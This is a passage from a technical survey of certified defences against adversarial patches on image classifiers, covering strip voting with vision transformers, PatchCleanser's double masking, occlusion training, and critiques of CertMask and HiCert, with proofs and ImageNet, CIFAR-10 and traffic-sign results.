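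Smoothed ViT, the defence by Salman and colleagues, deletes every token whose square of the image is completely hidden. A 224×224 photograph has 196 tokens, and a strip of width 19 usually touches 28 of them. The remaining tokens still encode their positions, so the deletion loses no information. The computation in self-attention grows quadratically with the number of tokens, while in the other layers it grows linearly. With so few tokens, the other layers account for most of the computation, so the total for each vote is roughly proportional to the strip's width.

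Salman and colleagues took networks trained on ordinary photographs and trained them for another 30 epochs on random strips of width 19. The table gives their ImageNet results, with accuracies in per cent and times for 1,024 photographs. A stride of 10 means the defender classifies only every tenth strip. ViT-S is about the size of ResNet-50, and ViT-B is about two thirds the size of Wide ResNet-101.

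| Network | Strip width | Stride | Clean | Certified, 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 1 | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 19 | 1 | 63.5 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 19 | 1 | 61.4 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 24.1 | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 1 | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 1 | 73.2 | 43.0 | 38.2 | 34.1 | 58.7 |
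| ViT-B | 19 | 10 | 68.3 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 31.4 | 3.2 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 10 | 72.6 | 41.3 | 36.1 | 30.8 | 5.9 |

Smoothed ViT-B had a certified accuracy 12 percentage points higher than PatchGuard with BagNet-17 against patches covering 2% of the image. With strips of width 37, the smoothed ViT-B's clean accuracy was three points below that of an undefended ResNet-50, though an undefended ViT-B reaches 81.8%.

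Deleting tokens makes the transformers faster but doesn't explain their accuracy, which barely changed when Salman and colleagues kept all the tokens. They suggest that transformers do better on strips because self-attention can focus on the visible part from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network widens its receptive field gradually and mixes in blank pixels.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the transformer, because training also has a large effect. In a separate experiment, Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on strips of width 37 instead of 19, which raised its certified accuracy from 18% to 27%, only six points behind ViT-S. In *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) found that a convolutional network could do better than a transformer. With strips of width 37, their ResNeXt-101 reached 36.7%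 certified accuracy against 2% patches, compared with 31.9% for an unmodified ViT-B of about the same size, but it took four times as long.

### Skipping strips

With a stride of s, the patch can reach at most ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉ votes. (Salman and colleagues' printed formula leaves out b, but their results fit this version.) For strips of width 19 and a stride of 10, this gives five votes for both a 24×24 patch, which covers about 1% of the photograph, and a 32×32 patch, so ViT-B has the same certified accuracy against both in the table. Rounding up has little effect for the larger patch, but it lowers certified accuracy against the smaller one by seven points. A larger stride can therefore raise or lower certified accuracy, depending on the rounding.

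The formula also assumes that the strips are evenly spaced around the image. With a stride of 10 on 224 columns, the last strip starts at column 220, only four columns before the first. If the strips wrap around, a 32×32 patch at the left edge can touch the six that start at columns 210, 220, 0, 10, 20 and 30. The strided results may therefore be slightly too high. A stride that divides 224, such as 8, would avoid the problem.

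### Better training for strips

The next two defences kept the voting rule and improved the transformer's training. ECViT, by Chen and colleagues, trains the network to reconstruct first a whole image from about 60% of it, then a region covering 60% from a band covering 30%, and finally a region covering 30% from a single strip. The network predicts tokens from another trained network, not pixels. ECViT also processes only the tokens inside each strip and handles several strips in parallel.

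ViP starts from a masked autoencoder, a transformer already trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. Li, Zhang and Xie then trained it on strips with the same settings as Smoothed ViT. The table compares the defences' accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent.

| Defence | Strip width | Stride | Clean | Certified, 2% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ViT, base model | 37 | 1 | 73.2 | 38.2 |
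| ECViT, base model | 37 | 1 | 78.6 | 41.7 |
| ViP, base model | 37 | 1 | 75.8 | 40.4 |
| ViP, large model | 19 | 5 | 74.1 | 45.4 |

Much of ECViT's gain in certified accuracy comes from the first of its three stages of reconstruction. Chen and colleagues' unmodified ViT-B reached 31.9%, and ECViT reached 38.8% after one stage, 40.7% after two and 41.7% after all three. ECViT took 40.5 seconds to process 1,024 photographs, compared with 136.8 for the unmodified transformer. These times include preparing the images and were measured on an older graphics card, so they aren't comparable with Smoothed ViT's.

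On CIFAR-10 with strips of width 4, Smoothed ViT reached 90.8% clean and 67.6% certified accuracy against 4×4 patches, and ECViT reached 93.5% and 76.4%. Both papers compare these results with a certified accuracy of 9.3% for Clipped BagNet, but the PatchGuard paper reports that figure for larger 5×5 patches, so the comparison makes Clipped BagNet look worse than it is.

A defender can improve on the 2Δ rule by checking each block of neighbouring strips separately, as BagCert does with its regions. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models with Top-k Predictions* (2025) lists MajorCert among the methods that exclude impossible attacks in this way. It also reports that masking now outperforms voting at certifying a single predicted label.

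### How wide a strip should be

A wider strip, like a larger receptive field in BagNet, gives the network more information but lets a patch affect more votes. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches. The accuracies are percentages of validation images.

| Strip width | Votes the patch can reach | Lead must exceed | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 32 | 10 | 72.6 | 50.9 |
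| 2 | 6 of 32 | 12 | 77.7 | 54.1 |
| 4 | 8 of 32 | 16 | 84.0 | 58.1 |
| 6 | 10 of 32 | 20 | 87.9 | 56.3 |
| 8 | 12 of 32 | 24 | 90.7 | 52.9 |
| 11 | 15 of 32 | 30 | 92.3 | 45.1 |

Certified accuracy peaks at a strip width of 4 and falls slowly at first as the strips widen. Going from 4 to 6 raises clean accuracy by almost four points and lowers certified accuracy by less than two. At a width of 11, where the vote has to be almost unanimous, 45% of images still get a certificate.

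Strip width is easier to choose on ImageNet. When Salman and colleagues widened the strips from 19 to 37 pixels at test time, without retraining, ViT-B gained four points of clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy against 2% patches hardly changed, although the required lead rose from 100 to 136 of the 224 votes. Votes from the wider strips evidently agreed more often, which made up for the larger required lead.

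The best strip width on CIFAR-10 seemed not to depend on the patch size, so the defender can use one trained network for many patch sizes. The defender can also make predictions without knowing the patch size, because only the certificate depends on it. With PatchGuard, however, the defender has to choose a mask size before classifying an image.

### Checking the vote at run time

A defender can also check the vote outside a test set, on a camera image whose true label is unknown and which may already contain a patch. Levine and Feizi's theorem holds for any image, clean or patched. If the winning label leads by more than 2Δ votes, every image that differs from this one only inside an m×m patch gets the same label.

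Suppose the camera delivers x', a patched version of an unknown clean image x. The theorem covers x because it differs from x' only inside the patch. If the lead on x' is above 2Δ, x would have received the same label, so the patch has not changed the prediction. This check is harder to pass with masking because the patch stays visible in most of the masked copies.

An attacker can still prevent certification without changing the label. For example, if a clean CIFAR-10 image gets 29 votes for "dog" and 3 for "cat" with strips of width 4, a 5×5 patch can switch eight votes, making the count 21 to 11. The label is still "dog", but the lead has fallen from 26 to 10. Because a patch can change the lead by 16, the defender can no longer prove that the label is unaffected.

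The run-time check is guaranteed to succeed under attack only if the clean image has a lead of more than 4Δ, because the patch can reduce the lead by 2Δ and the check requires more than 2Δ to remain. For 5×5 patches, 4Δ is 32, the total number of votes, so the guarantee is practically impossible to obtain. For 2×2 patches, a lead above 20 is enough.

A successful check doesn't prove that the label is correct, since the network may misclassify the clean image too. It also doesn't cover patches wider than m. Within those limits, the votes already counted are enough for the defender to decide whether to rely on each prediction.

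## PatchCleanser: masking the patch out of the image

Masking hides one small square of the image at a time, so most of the object usually stays visible, whereas strip voting hides most of the image for each vote. The difficulty is deciding which masked predictions to trust. When they disagree, Minority Reports raises an alert but does not recover the label, while PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues, uses a second round of masks to recover it.

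### Minority Reports: an alert when predictions disagree

In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) defended against 5×5 patches. They slid a grey 7×7 square over the image one pixel at a time and classified the image at every position. Because the square is two pixels wider and taller than the patch, it covers the patch completely at nine neighbouring positions (a 3×3 block). The predictions at those positions are the same as they would be without an attack.

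In the simplest version of the defence, each 3×3 block of predictions votes for a class if all nine agree, and otherwise abstains. If all the votes are for the same class, the defence returns that class. If two classes receive votes, it raises an alert. Scattered mistakes on a clean image don't affect the result, because a block votes for a wrong class only if the network makes the same mistake nine times. The full version is more tolerant. It drops the network's lowest confidence value in the block, averages the rest, and records a vote if the average reaches a threshold τ.

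An image is certified if every block votes for the correct class on the clean image, with no abstentions. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, at least one of these votes stays the same, so any votes he produces for another class trigger an alert.

Near the border, this argument works only if the masks can extend past the edge of the image. McCoyd and colleagues describe a 22×22 grid of masks for 28×28 digits that lies entirely inside the image, and only one mask covers a patch in the corner. As described, the certificate is therefore not guaranteed to hold for patches within a pixel or so of the edge.

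The guarantee covers only detection, because the defence has no way to determine which of two conflicting votes is right. A small cluster of votes for "five" among many for "three" may be the only correct votes left after an attack, or it may be a group of mistakes on a clean image of a three. The defence raises an alert instead of returning a label in both cases, so an attacker can force constant alerts with a sticker that changes some of the votes to another class.

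McCoyd and colleagues count false alerts on clean images as errors in both clean and certified accuracy. Otherwise, a defence that raised an alert on every image would score 100%. The table shows clean and certified accuracy, in per cent, against 5×5 patches at three threshold settings.

| Dataset | Low threshold | Middle | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8 / 77.6 | 90.6 / 62.1 | 92.4 / 43.8 |
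| Fashion-MNIST | 85.4 / 84.3 | 93.0 / 69.4 | 93.9 / 42.0 |
| MNIST | 95.1 / 94.9 | 99.0 / 75.8 | 99.4 / 64.2 |

With a low threshold, few blocks abstain, so more images meet the condition for a certificate. But clusters of mistakes on clean images also become votes and cause false alerts. The network alone classified 92.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the low threshold reduced clean accuracy by almost 14 points. McCoyd and colleagues compare their results with the 30.3% that Chiang and colleagues certified on CIFAR-10. That figure is for recovery, a stronger guarantee, so the comparison favours Minority Reports.

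Moving the mask one pixel at a time also takes a lot of computation. A 32×32 CIFAR-10 image has 676 mask positions, and a 224×224 photograph with a 34×34 mask has 36,481. McCoyd and colleagues suggest larger steps with larger masks for such images. PatchGuard++ avoids most of this computation by masking features instead of pixels, and ScaleCert checks the most important neurons in the network's early layers for signs of a patch.

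### A few masks for every position

PatchCleanser also uses larger steps, and it needs only one mask to cover each patch position, not nine. Along one side of the image, let the patch be p pixels wide and let a new mask start every s pixels. The hardest patch to cover starts one pixel before the next mask does. It therefore starts s − 1 pixels after the current mask and ends p + s − 1 pixels after the current mask's start. A mask of width

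m = p + s − 1

just covers it, and also covers every patch that starts earlier within the same step. The last mask lies flush against the far edge of the image.

The defender can choose the number of masks per side, k, to suit his computing budget. For an image n pixels wide, Xiang and colleagues set the stride to

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉.

For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 photograph and k = 6, the stride is 33 and the masks are 64 pixels wide. They start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. Using the same positions for the rows gives 36 square masks, each hiding about 8% of the photograph. For each of the 37,249 possible patch positions, at least one mask covers the whole patch.

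With k = 3, nine masks are enough, but each is 96 pixels wide and hides 18% of the image. Using fewer masks reduces computation but makes the image harder for the network to classify.

### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser classifies an image as follows:

1. Classify the image under each mask in turn. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. For each mask that gave a different label, keep the mask in place and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all these two-mask predictions match the label from the first mask alone, return that label.
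3. If no dissenting mask passes this test, return the most common label.

The second round works because if the first mask hides the patch, the rest of the image is clean, and adding a second mask should not change the prediction. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks will hide it, and the prediction should change.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog, and a patch makes the network see a cat. To keep the example small, there are only four masks, and mask 3 is the one that hides the patch. Masks 1 and 2 give "cat", mask 3 gives "dog" and mask 4 gives "fox". The most common label is "cat", so PatchCleanser tests the two dissenting masks:

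| First mask | Alone | With mask 1 | With mask 2 | With mask 3 | With mask 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask 3 | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | passes |
| Mask 4 | fox | cat | fox | dog | fox | fails |

PatchCleanser returns "dog", although only one of the four first-round predictions was right.

### Why the answer is correct

The proof needs one condition, which Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness. The network must give the correct label y on the clean image under every pair of masks. A pair can be the same mask twice, so the network must also be correct under each mask alone.

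For any allowed patch the attacker adds, some mask m\* hides it completely. The attacked image under m\* has the same pixels as the clean image under m\*, so the network predicts y under m\* alone and under m\* combined with any other mask.

If all the first-round predictions agree, they must agree on y, because m\* gives y. PatchCleanser then returns the correct label.

If they disagree and y is the most common label, every dissenting mask gives a wrong label. When PatchCleanser adds m\* to a dissenting mask, m\* covers the patch and the prediction is y, which differs from that mask's label. So every dissenting mask fails, and PatchCleanser returns the most common label, y.

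If the most common label is wrong, m\* is a dissenting mask. All its two-mask predictions are y, so it passes. Other dissenting masks may have wrong labels, but each of these fails because pairing it with m\* gives y. So only y can pass, regardless of the order in which PatchCleanser tests the masks.

This argument does not depend on how the network works inside, so it holds for any classifier that always gives the same label for the same pixels.

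Two-mask correctness is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. The proof assumes the attacker can choose the model's prediction on every masked image where any part of the patch is visible, but a real patch rarely gives the attacker that much control.

### Certifying and classifying cost different amounts

Certifying an image with a 6×6 grid takes 36 predictions under single masks and one for each of the 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs of masks, or 666 in total. The defender runs these on labelled test images before deployment to measure certified accuracy, and can stop checking an image at the first mistake. The deployed system doesn't have to repeat them.

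PatchCleanser classifies an ordinary image with 36 predictions if they all agree. Each mask whose prediction differs from the majority adds at most 35 more, so an image with one such mask needs 71. If nearly every mask gives a different label, PatchCleanser may have to make all 666 possible predictions.

Xiang and colleagues timed PatchCleanser on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, one photograph at a time. An undefended vision transformer took 16.7 milliseconds per photograph. PatchCleanser took 672, about 40 times as long, so clean photographs seldom needed much more than the first round. At the same speed, 666 predictions would take about 11 seconds. An attacker who cannot change the label might therefore still slow the system down with a patch that makes the predictions differ across many masks. The predictions within a round don't depend on each other, so they can be split across several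 graphics cards.

PatchCleanser runs faster with fewer masks but certifies fewer images. With a 2×2 grid, it took 79 milliseconds, but each mask hid a third of the photograph. Certified accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet photographs against 2% patches was 44.3%, compared with 62.2% for the 6×6 grid. Clean accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 82.7%.

Xiang and colleagues also give a second-round procedure with a much better worst case, called challenger masking. It takes a candidate mask and a challenger mask with different labels and makes a new prediction with both applied. If the prediction matches the challenger's label, the challenger replaces the candidate. Otherwise the challenger is eliminated. The procedure repeats until all the remaining masks have the same label. Under two-mask correctness, the prediction is y whenever one of the two masks hides the patch, so the mask that hides the patch is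 never eliminated and the final label is y.

Each game eliminates one mask, so a 6×6 grid needs at most 36 + 35 = 71 predictions. Certified accuracy doesn't change because the certification condition is the same. Clean accuracy is slightly lower because a mask with a wrong label can win after a few games, whereas double masking accepts that label only if it stays the same under all 36 second masks.

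Later work reduces the computation in other ways. *PatchCURE* (2023) applies double masking to a grid of features as well as to pixels, and CertMask and MRCert reduce the number of masked predictions.

### Results with ordinary networks

Xiang and colleagues tested three networks with very different designs: a ResNet, a vision transformer (ViT) and ResMLP, which uses neither convolutions nor self-attention. All three used a 6×6 grid and had received the occlusion training described below. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. The "no defence" columns show the clean accuracy of the undefended networks.

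| Network | ImageNet, no defence | ImageNet, 1% patch | ImageNet, 2% patch | ImageNet, 3% patch | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, 5×5 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82.3 | 81.7 / 58.4 | 81.6 / 53.0 | 81.4 / 50.0 | 98.3 | 97.8 / 78.8 |
| ViT | 84.8 | 84.1 / 66.4 | 83.9 / 62.1 | 83.8 / 59.0 | 99.0 | 98.7 / 89.1 |
| ResMLP | 80.2 | 79.6 / 58.4 | 79.4 / 53.8 | 79.3 / 50.7 | 97.8 | 97.0 / 78.0 |

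The defence lowers clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. It mislabels a clean image mainly when one mask hides the object and the network then gives the same wrong label whichever second mask is added. The first mask then passes the second-round test, and PatchCleanser returns the wrong label.

Against 2% patches on ImageNet, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy with a transformer is 62.1%, higher than PatchGuard's clean accuracy of 54.6%. Part of this lead comes from using a better network. But ECViT, the best strip-voting defence with a transformer of the same size, certified only 41.7%, about 20 points less than PatchCleanser. This is probably because PatchCleanser gives the network more of the image: two masks leave at least 84% of the photograph visible, while a strip 37 pixels wide shows 17% of it. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which adapts the method to images with several labels, still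 describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art among certified patch defences for single labels.

A defender who wants few false alerts also gains little by settling for detection, which is a weaker guarantee than recovery. Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports, a detection defence, on ImageNet with their transformer and the same masks. At its best setting, it certified detection of 2% patches on 74.3% of photographs, but with more false alerts. At settings where Minority Reports and PatchCleanser both had a clean accuracy of about 84%, each certified around 60%.

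Xiang and colleagues tested how close PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is to its accuracy under real attacks. They optimised patches against the undefended transformer and then applied PatchCleanser. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, PatchCleanser classified 77.2% correctly when the attack used one location and 100 steps, and 69.9% when it used ten locations and 200 steps. Certified accuracy on the same photographs was 63.6%. The patches were not optimised against PatchCleanser itself, so a better attack might narrow the remaining gap of about six points.

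### Large patches, small objects and long rectangles

With the number of masks fixed at 36, PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of ImageNet photographs against 64×64 patches and 20.5% against 112×112 patches. For the 112×112 patches, each mask was 130 pixels wide and hid a third of the photograph, yet clean accuracy stayed above 80%. Against 192×192 patches, the masks hid most of the image and clean accuracy dropped to 0.1%, the same as random guessing. Overestimating the patch size reduced accuracy much less. When Xiang and colleagues assumed four times the true area of a 32×32 patch, clean accuracy barely changed and certified accuracy declined gradually.

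Photographs with larger objects are more likely to get a certificate, since a mask or the patch can hide a small object completely. The kind of object also matters. Against 2% patches, PatchCleanser certified every test photograph of African hunting dogs, hamsters and two kinds of flower. It certified only 4% of the photographs of Appenzellers, a Swiss dog breed, and 4% of those of screens. Both classes resemble other ImageNet classes, such as other Swiss mountain dogs and computer monitors, so hiding one detail may be enough to change the label.

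The same proof works for other patch shapes, but they need different masks. Xiang and colleagues considered an attacker who can use any rectangle covering up to 1% of the photograph, about 500 pixels. Every such rectangle fits inside at least one of six shapes: 5×224, 12×83, 23×38, 39×20, 84×12 and 224×5. For example, a rectangle between 6 and 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide, so it fits inside the 12×83 shape. The defender builds a covering mask set for each shape and runs double masking with all six sets together.

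On 500 ImageNet photographs, this certified 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the patch could only be a 1% square. Clean accuracy was 85.4%, slightly higher than the 84.2% with squares. Xiang and colleagues explain that a wrong label produced under one mask must now stay the same under more second masks to be accepted. The method can also handle several patches by using combinations of masks instead of single ones.

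### Training networks to cope with masks

PatchCleanser works with any network, but how many images it certifies depends on how well the network recognizes masked objects. McCoyd and colleagues had already found that Minority Reports worked very poorly unless they trained the network on images with a random square hidden. This training hardly changed the network's accuracy on unmasked images.

Xiang and colleagues used a similar method called Cutout. During training, they hid two 128×128 squares at random places in each 224×224 image. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent with and without Cutout. The patches cover 2% of the image on ImageNet and 2.4% on the other two datasets. SVHN consists of small photographs of house numbers, each centred on one digit.

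| Network | ImageNet, without | with Cutout | CIFAR-10, without | with Cutout | SVHN, without | with Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 41.6 | 53.0 | 39.4 | 78.8 | 0.9 | 65.3 |
| ViT | 59.4 | 62.1 | 77.5 | 89.1 | 18.4 | 71.7 |
| ResMLP | 53.1 | 53.8 | 62.0 | 78.0 | 8.8 | 57.0 |

Without Cutout training, the ResNet classified 96.6% of clean house-number images correctly, but PatchCleanser could certify almost none of its predictions. A mask over the centre can remove the stroke that distinguishes one digit from another, and one wrong prediction among the 666 mask combinations is enough to lose the certificate. Transformers need Cutout training less. Xiang and colleagues think this is because transformers are more robust to missing pixels, as earlier work had found.

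Random squares don't often match the pair of masks that gives the highest loss. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore trained networks on high-loss masks. Finding the highest-loss combination exactly takes 666 predictions per training image. Their method, Greedy Cutout, finds the single mask with the highest loss, then the second mask that gives the highest loss when added to the first, which takes 36 + 35 = 71 predictions. The resulting pair is hard for the network but may not be the hardest.

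A faster version starts with the nine 100×100 masks of a 3×3 grid. The 6×6 grid for the same patch has 69×69 masks, and four of these together exactly cover each large mask. The search finds the worst large mask with nine predictions, then the worst of the four small masks that cover it with four more. The two rounds take 26 predictions in total and produce two difficult training images, one with large masks and one with small ones.

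The table compares this faster version with ordinary Cutout on clean and certified accuracy, in per cent. Certification uses a 6×6 grid. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network.

| Network | ImageNet, 3% patch, Cutout | Greedy Cutout | CIFAR-10, 5×5 patch, Cutout | Greedy Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 81.1 / 50.9 | 80.8 / 56.6 | 97.5 / 77.8 | 97.5 / 84.3 |
| ViT | 83.1 / 58.1 | 82.0 / 62.3 | 98.6 / 87.9 | 98.8 / 92.0 |
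| ConvNeXt | 82.1 / 55.0 | 81.0 / 59.4 | 98.0 / 82.8 | 97.8 / 87.3 |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy against 3% patches rose by four to six points, and clean accuracy fell by about one point or less. Against 1% patches, the transformer's certified accuracy rose only from 65.2% to 65.6%, while the other two networks gained three to five points.

Choosing difficult masks was essential. When Saha and colleagues trained the ResNet on random pairs from PatchCleanser's mask sets, it certified 50.3% of ImageNet photographs against 3% patches, about the same as with ordinary Cutout. It certified 51.1% when they instead hid the regions that Grad-CAM, a standard explanation method, marked as most important. The exhaustive search was too slow for the 6×6 grid on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it led to 85.1% of images being certified, less than a point more than with the 26-prediction version.

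The gain on house numbers is less certain. Saha and colleagues report that Greedy Cutout raised the ResNet's certified accuracy there from 55.5% to 67.5%. But Xiang and colleagues had measured 65.3% using ordinary Cutout with the same grid and patch size. Compared with that result, the gain is 2.2 points rather than 12.

### German traffic signs

Traffic signs have the same weakness as house numbers. Round German speed limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 km/h differ only in the digits in the middle. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran PatchCleanser on a standard set of German signs in 43 classes. They used a small convolutional network on 32×32 images and a ResNet-50 on 128×128 images. The patches covered about 2.4% of the image, and both networks used a 6×6 grid of masks.

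With ordinary training, the ResNet-50 classified 96.1% of clean images correctly with the defence applied, but only 4.8% of images got a certificate. Saxena and colleagues looked for the cause in the small network, where 1.7% of images got one. Its error rate was about 3% with a single mask near the border, but 50–59% with each of the four central masks. None of the 651 speed limit signs in the test got a certificate.

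Saxena and colleagues then trained both networks on images masked with random pairs from the defence's own mask set. Half the time, they drew one of the two masks from the central 4×4 part of the grid, and otherwise from the whole grid. The defence and the certification procedure stayed the same, so the proof still applies. The table shows the results in per cent. For the last two columns, they optimised a patch for each image against the undefended network.

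| Network and training | Clean, with defence | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, own masks | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, own masks | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

PatchCleanser slightly lowered the accuracy of normally trained networks under attack, because they misclassified the masked signs. When the networks were trained with the masks, it improved accuracy under attack for both. The ResNet-50's certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, but its clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

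Saxena and colleagues label the ordinary networks "PatchCleanser", but those networks lack the Cutout training that PatchCleanser uses by default. The jump from 4.8% to 60.0% therefore shows how much occlusion training matters on signs, but not that training with the defence's own masks is better than Cutout. Saha and colleagues' results suggest that training with random pairs from the mask set is no better than Cutout on photographs. Drawing more masks from the centre may help with signs, but Saxena and colleagues did not test this separately.

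The study also used only 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and trained each network once per method, so the results don't show how much accuracy varies between training runs. All the patches were digital, and the study didn't test printed stickers or real cameras. Saxena and colleagues don't report a separate certified accuracy for speed limit signs after the new training, although those signs were the clearest failure before it. When a mask completely hides both digits, training can't enable a network to recover the number from the rest of the sign.

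## CertMask and MRCert: fewer masked predictions, and certificates for patched inputs

PatchCleanser finds the right label by adding a second mask when the first round of predictions disagrees. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, proposed a defence with only one round. It claims 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser with the same kind of transformer. However, the published decision rule does not seem to guarantee that the defence will recover the right label.

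### Covering every position k times

To cover every position once, CertMask starts a new mask every M − p pixels, where p is the width of the patch and M the width of a mask. (PatchCleanser's formula allows one pixel more.) For extra coverage, it packs the masks m times as densely across the image and n times as densely down it, so that at least k = m × n masks cover each position. An image L pixels wide and tall needs

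⌈mL/(M − p)⌉ × ⌈nL/(M − p)⌉

masks. A mask that runs past one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge.

For 2% patches, Lyu and colleagues use 48×48 masks with m = 3 and n = 2, so k = 6. With p = 32, the formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Each mask hides less than 5% of the photograph, while a pair of PatchCleanser's masks hides up to 16%.

Lyu and colleagues say that CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's grows with the square of that number. This is true in the worst case if both methods use the same mask set, but PatchCleanser uses only 36 masks and never needs more than 666 predictions. The CertMask paper gives no running times or mask totals for comparison.

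The paper's title also calls the coverage "theoretically optimal". The proof allows the centre of the patch to lie anywhere in the image, even on the border, where half the patch would be outside. If the whole patch has to fit inside the image, as the paper's threat model requires, 12 masks per side are enough to cover each position once, while the formula gives 14.

### Why coverage is not enough for recovery

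CertMask classifies the image once under each mask. If all the predictions agree, it returns that label. If they disagree and one class appears exactly k times, it returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the most common class. The rule works if the patch makes every prediction wrong except the k made under masks that hide it.

The attacker doesn't have to change that many. For a photograph of a dog with 36 masks and k = 6, six masks hide the patch, so their predictions stay "dog". In the worst case, the attacker controls the other 30 predictions, turns 29 of them into "cat" and leaves one as "dog". Then "dog" appears seven times and "cat" 29 times. No class appears exactly six times, so CertMask returns "cat". This can happen even if all 36 predictions on the clean image were "dog", because they don't limit what the network predicts when the patch is visible.

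This may even happen by accident. In the 2% setting, neighbouring masks start five to eight pixels apart, so a mask next to one that hides the patch leaves only a narrow edge of it visible. The network may well classify some of these images correctly. The right class then appears more than k times, and the rule falls back on the majority.

Some patch positions are also covered by more than k masks. The theorems allow this because they guarantee at least k, but the decision rule relies on exactly k. The rows of masks start eight pixels apart, and each mask can hide a patch that starts up to 16 pixels below its top edge. If a patch starts level with one row, three rows hide it instead of two, so at least nine masks cover it. Even if every other prediction is "cat", "dog" appears nine or more times and CertMask returns "cat".

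Counting the predictions differently would not solve the problem. Suppose the model predicts "dog" under every mask that covers the top left corner and "cat" under every mask that covers the bottom right. The picture could be a dog with a patch in the top left or a cat with a patch in the bottom right. In the worst case, an attacker can produce the same predictions from either picture, so no rule based only on these predictions can be right in both cases. PatchCleanser gets the missing information by adding a second mask and predicting again.

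The paper's four theorems concern how many masks it takes to cover a patch, and none proves that the decision rule returns the right label. This objection rests on the published rule, not a demonstrated attack, and Lyu and colleagues may have checked more than the paper describes. But as published, the method seems to support only certified detection. A version that raised an alert at any disagreement would be sound for the same reason as Minority Reports, but its clean accuracy would fall from 84.5% to about the certified 75.5%, because every clean image without full agreement would trigger an alert.

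The reported results fit this reading. Against 3% patches, covering each position once certified 78.6% of images. Repeating the same masks six times also gave 78.6%, because a network returns the same label for the same pixels. Adding coverage with new mask positions instead lowered the figure to 74.0%. A drop is expected if all the predictions have to agree, since every new mask is another chance for a mistake. Detectors that rely on such agreement certify between 69% and 75% of ImageNet photographs against 2% patches, about the same as CertMask. Its 75.5% should therefore not be ranked against PatchCleanser's 62.1%, which is for recovery.

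Another result is hard to explain under either reading. Certified accuracy against 3% patches fell to about 62% with 120-pixel masks, yet the paper reports about 66.8% against patches 130 pixels wide, which need larger masks.

### HiCert: detection when masked predictions disagree

A detector based on agreement can certify a clean test image only if every masked prediction is correct. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines the images that fail this test. In one, the network classifies a 50 km/h sign correctly but predicts 100 km/h under some masks. An attacker can put the patch where one of these masks hides it, so the prediction under that mask stays 100 km/h. If the patch also makes the network predict 100 km/h on the whole image and under all the other masks, the predictions agree and the detector raises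 no alert.

Using such attacks with 32×32 patches, Zhou and colleagues could prevent the alert on almost all of the ImageNet photographs, and more than a quarter of the traffic signs, that could not be certified by agreement.

Their own detector, HiCert, also uses the network's confidence, the probability it gives to the predicted class. HiCert raises an alert if any masked prediction differs from the prediction on the whole image or has confidence below a threshold τ. It certifies a clean test image if every wrong masked prediction has confidence below τ.

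To see why this is enough, suppose that a patch makes the network misclassify the whole image, and let m\* be a mask that hides the patch. Under m\*, the network predicts the same label with the same confidence as it does on the clean image under the same mask. This prediction triggers an alert either way, because a correct label differs from the wrong label on the whole image, and an incorrect one has confidence below τ.

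The proof doesn't require the network to classify the clean image correctly. HiCert can therefore certify a misclassified image, meaning that it raises an alert on that image and on every patched version with a wrong label. Agreement across masks almost never helps here, since only one of 8,751 misclassified ImageNet photographs had correct predictions under every mask. With τ set to 0.8, HiCert certified about two thirds of these photographs.

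The table shows results, in per cent, on ImageNet against 2% patches. All rows use the same transformer, which classifies 82.5% of images correctly without a defence. The "certified" column covers only images that the transformer classifies correctly. The false alert rate is the share of correctly classified clean images that trigger an alert.

| Detector | Certified | Correct without an alert | False alert rate | Accuracy when there is no alert |
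|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 69.3 | 69.3 | 16.0 | 91.3 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9 | 61.4 | 25.6 | 94.3 |
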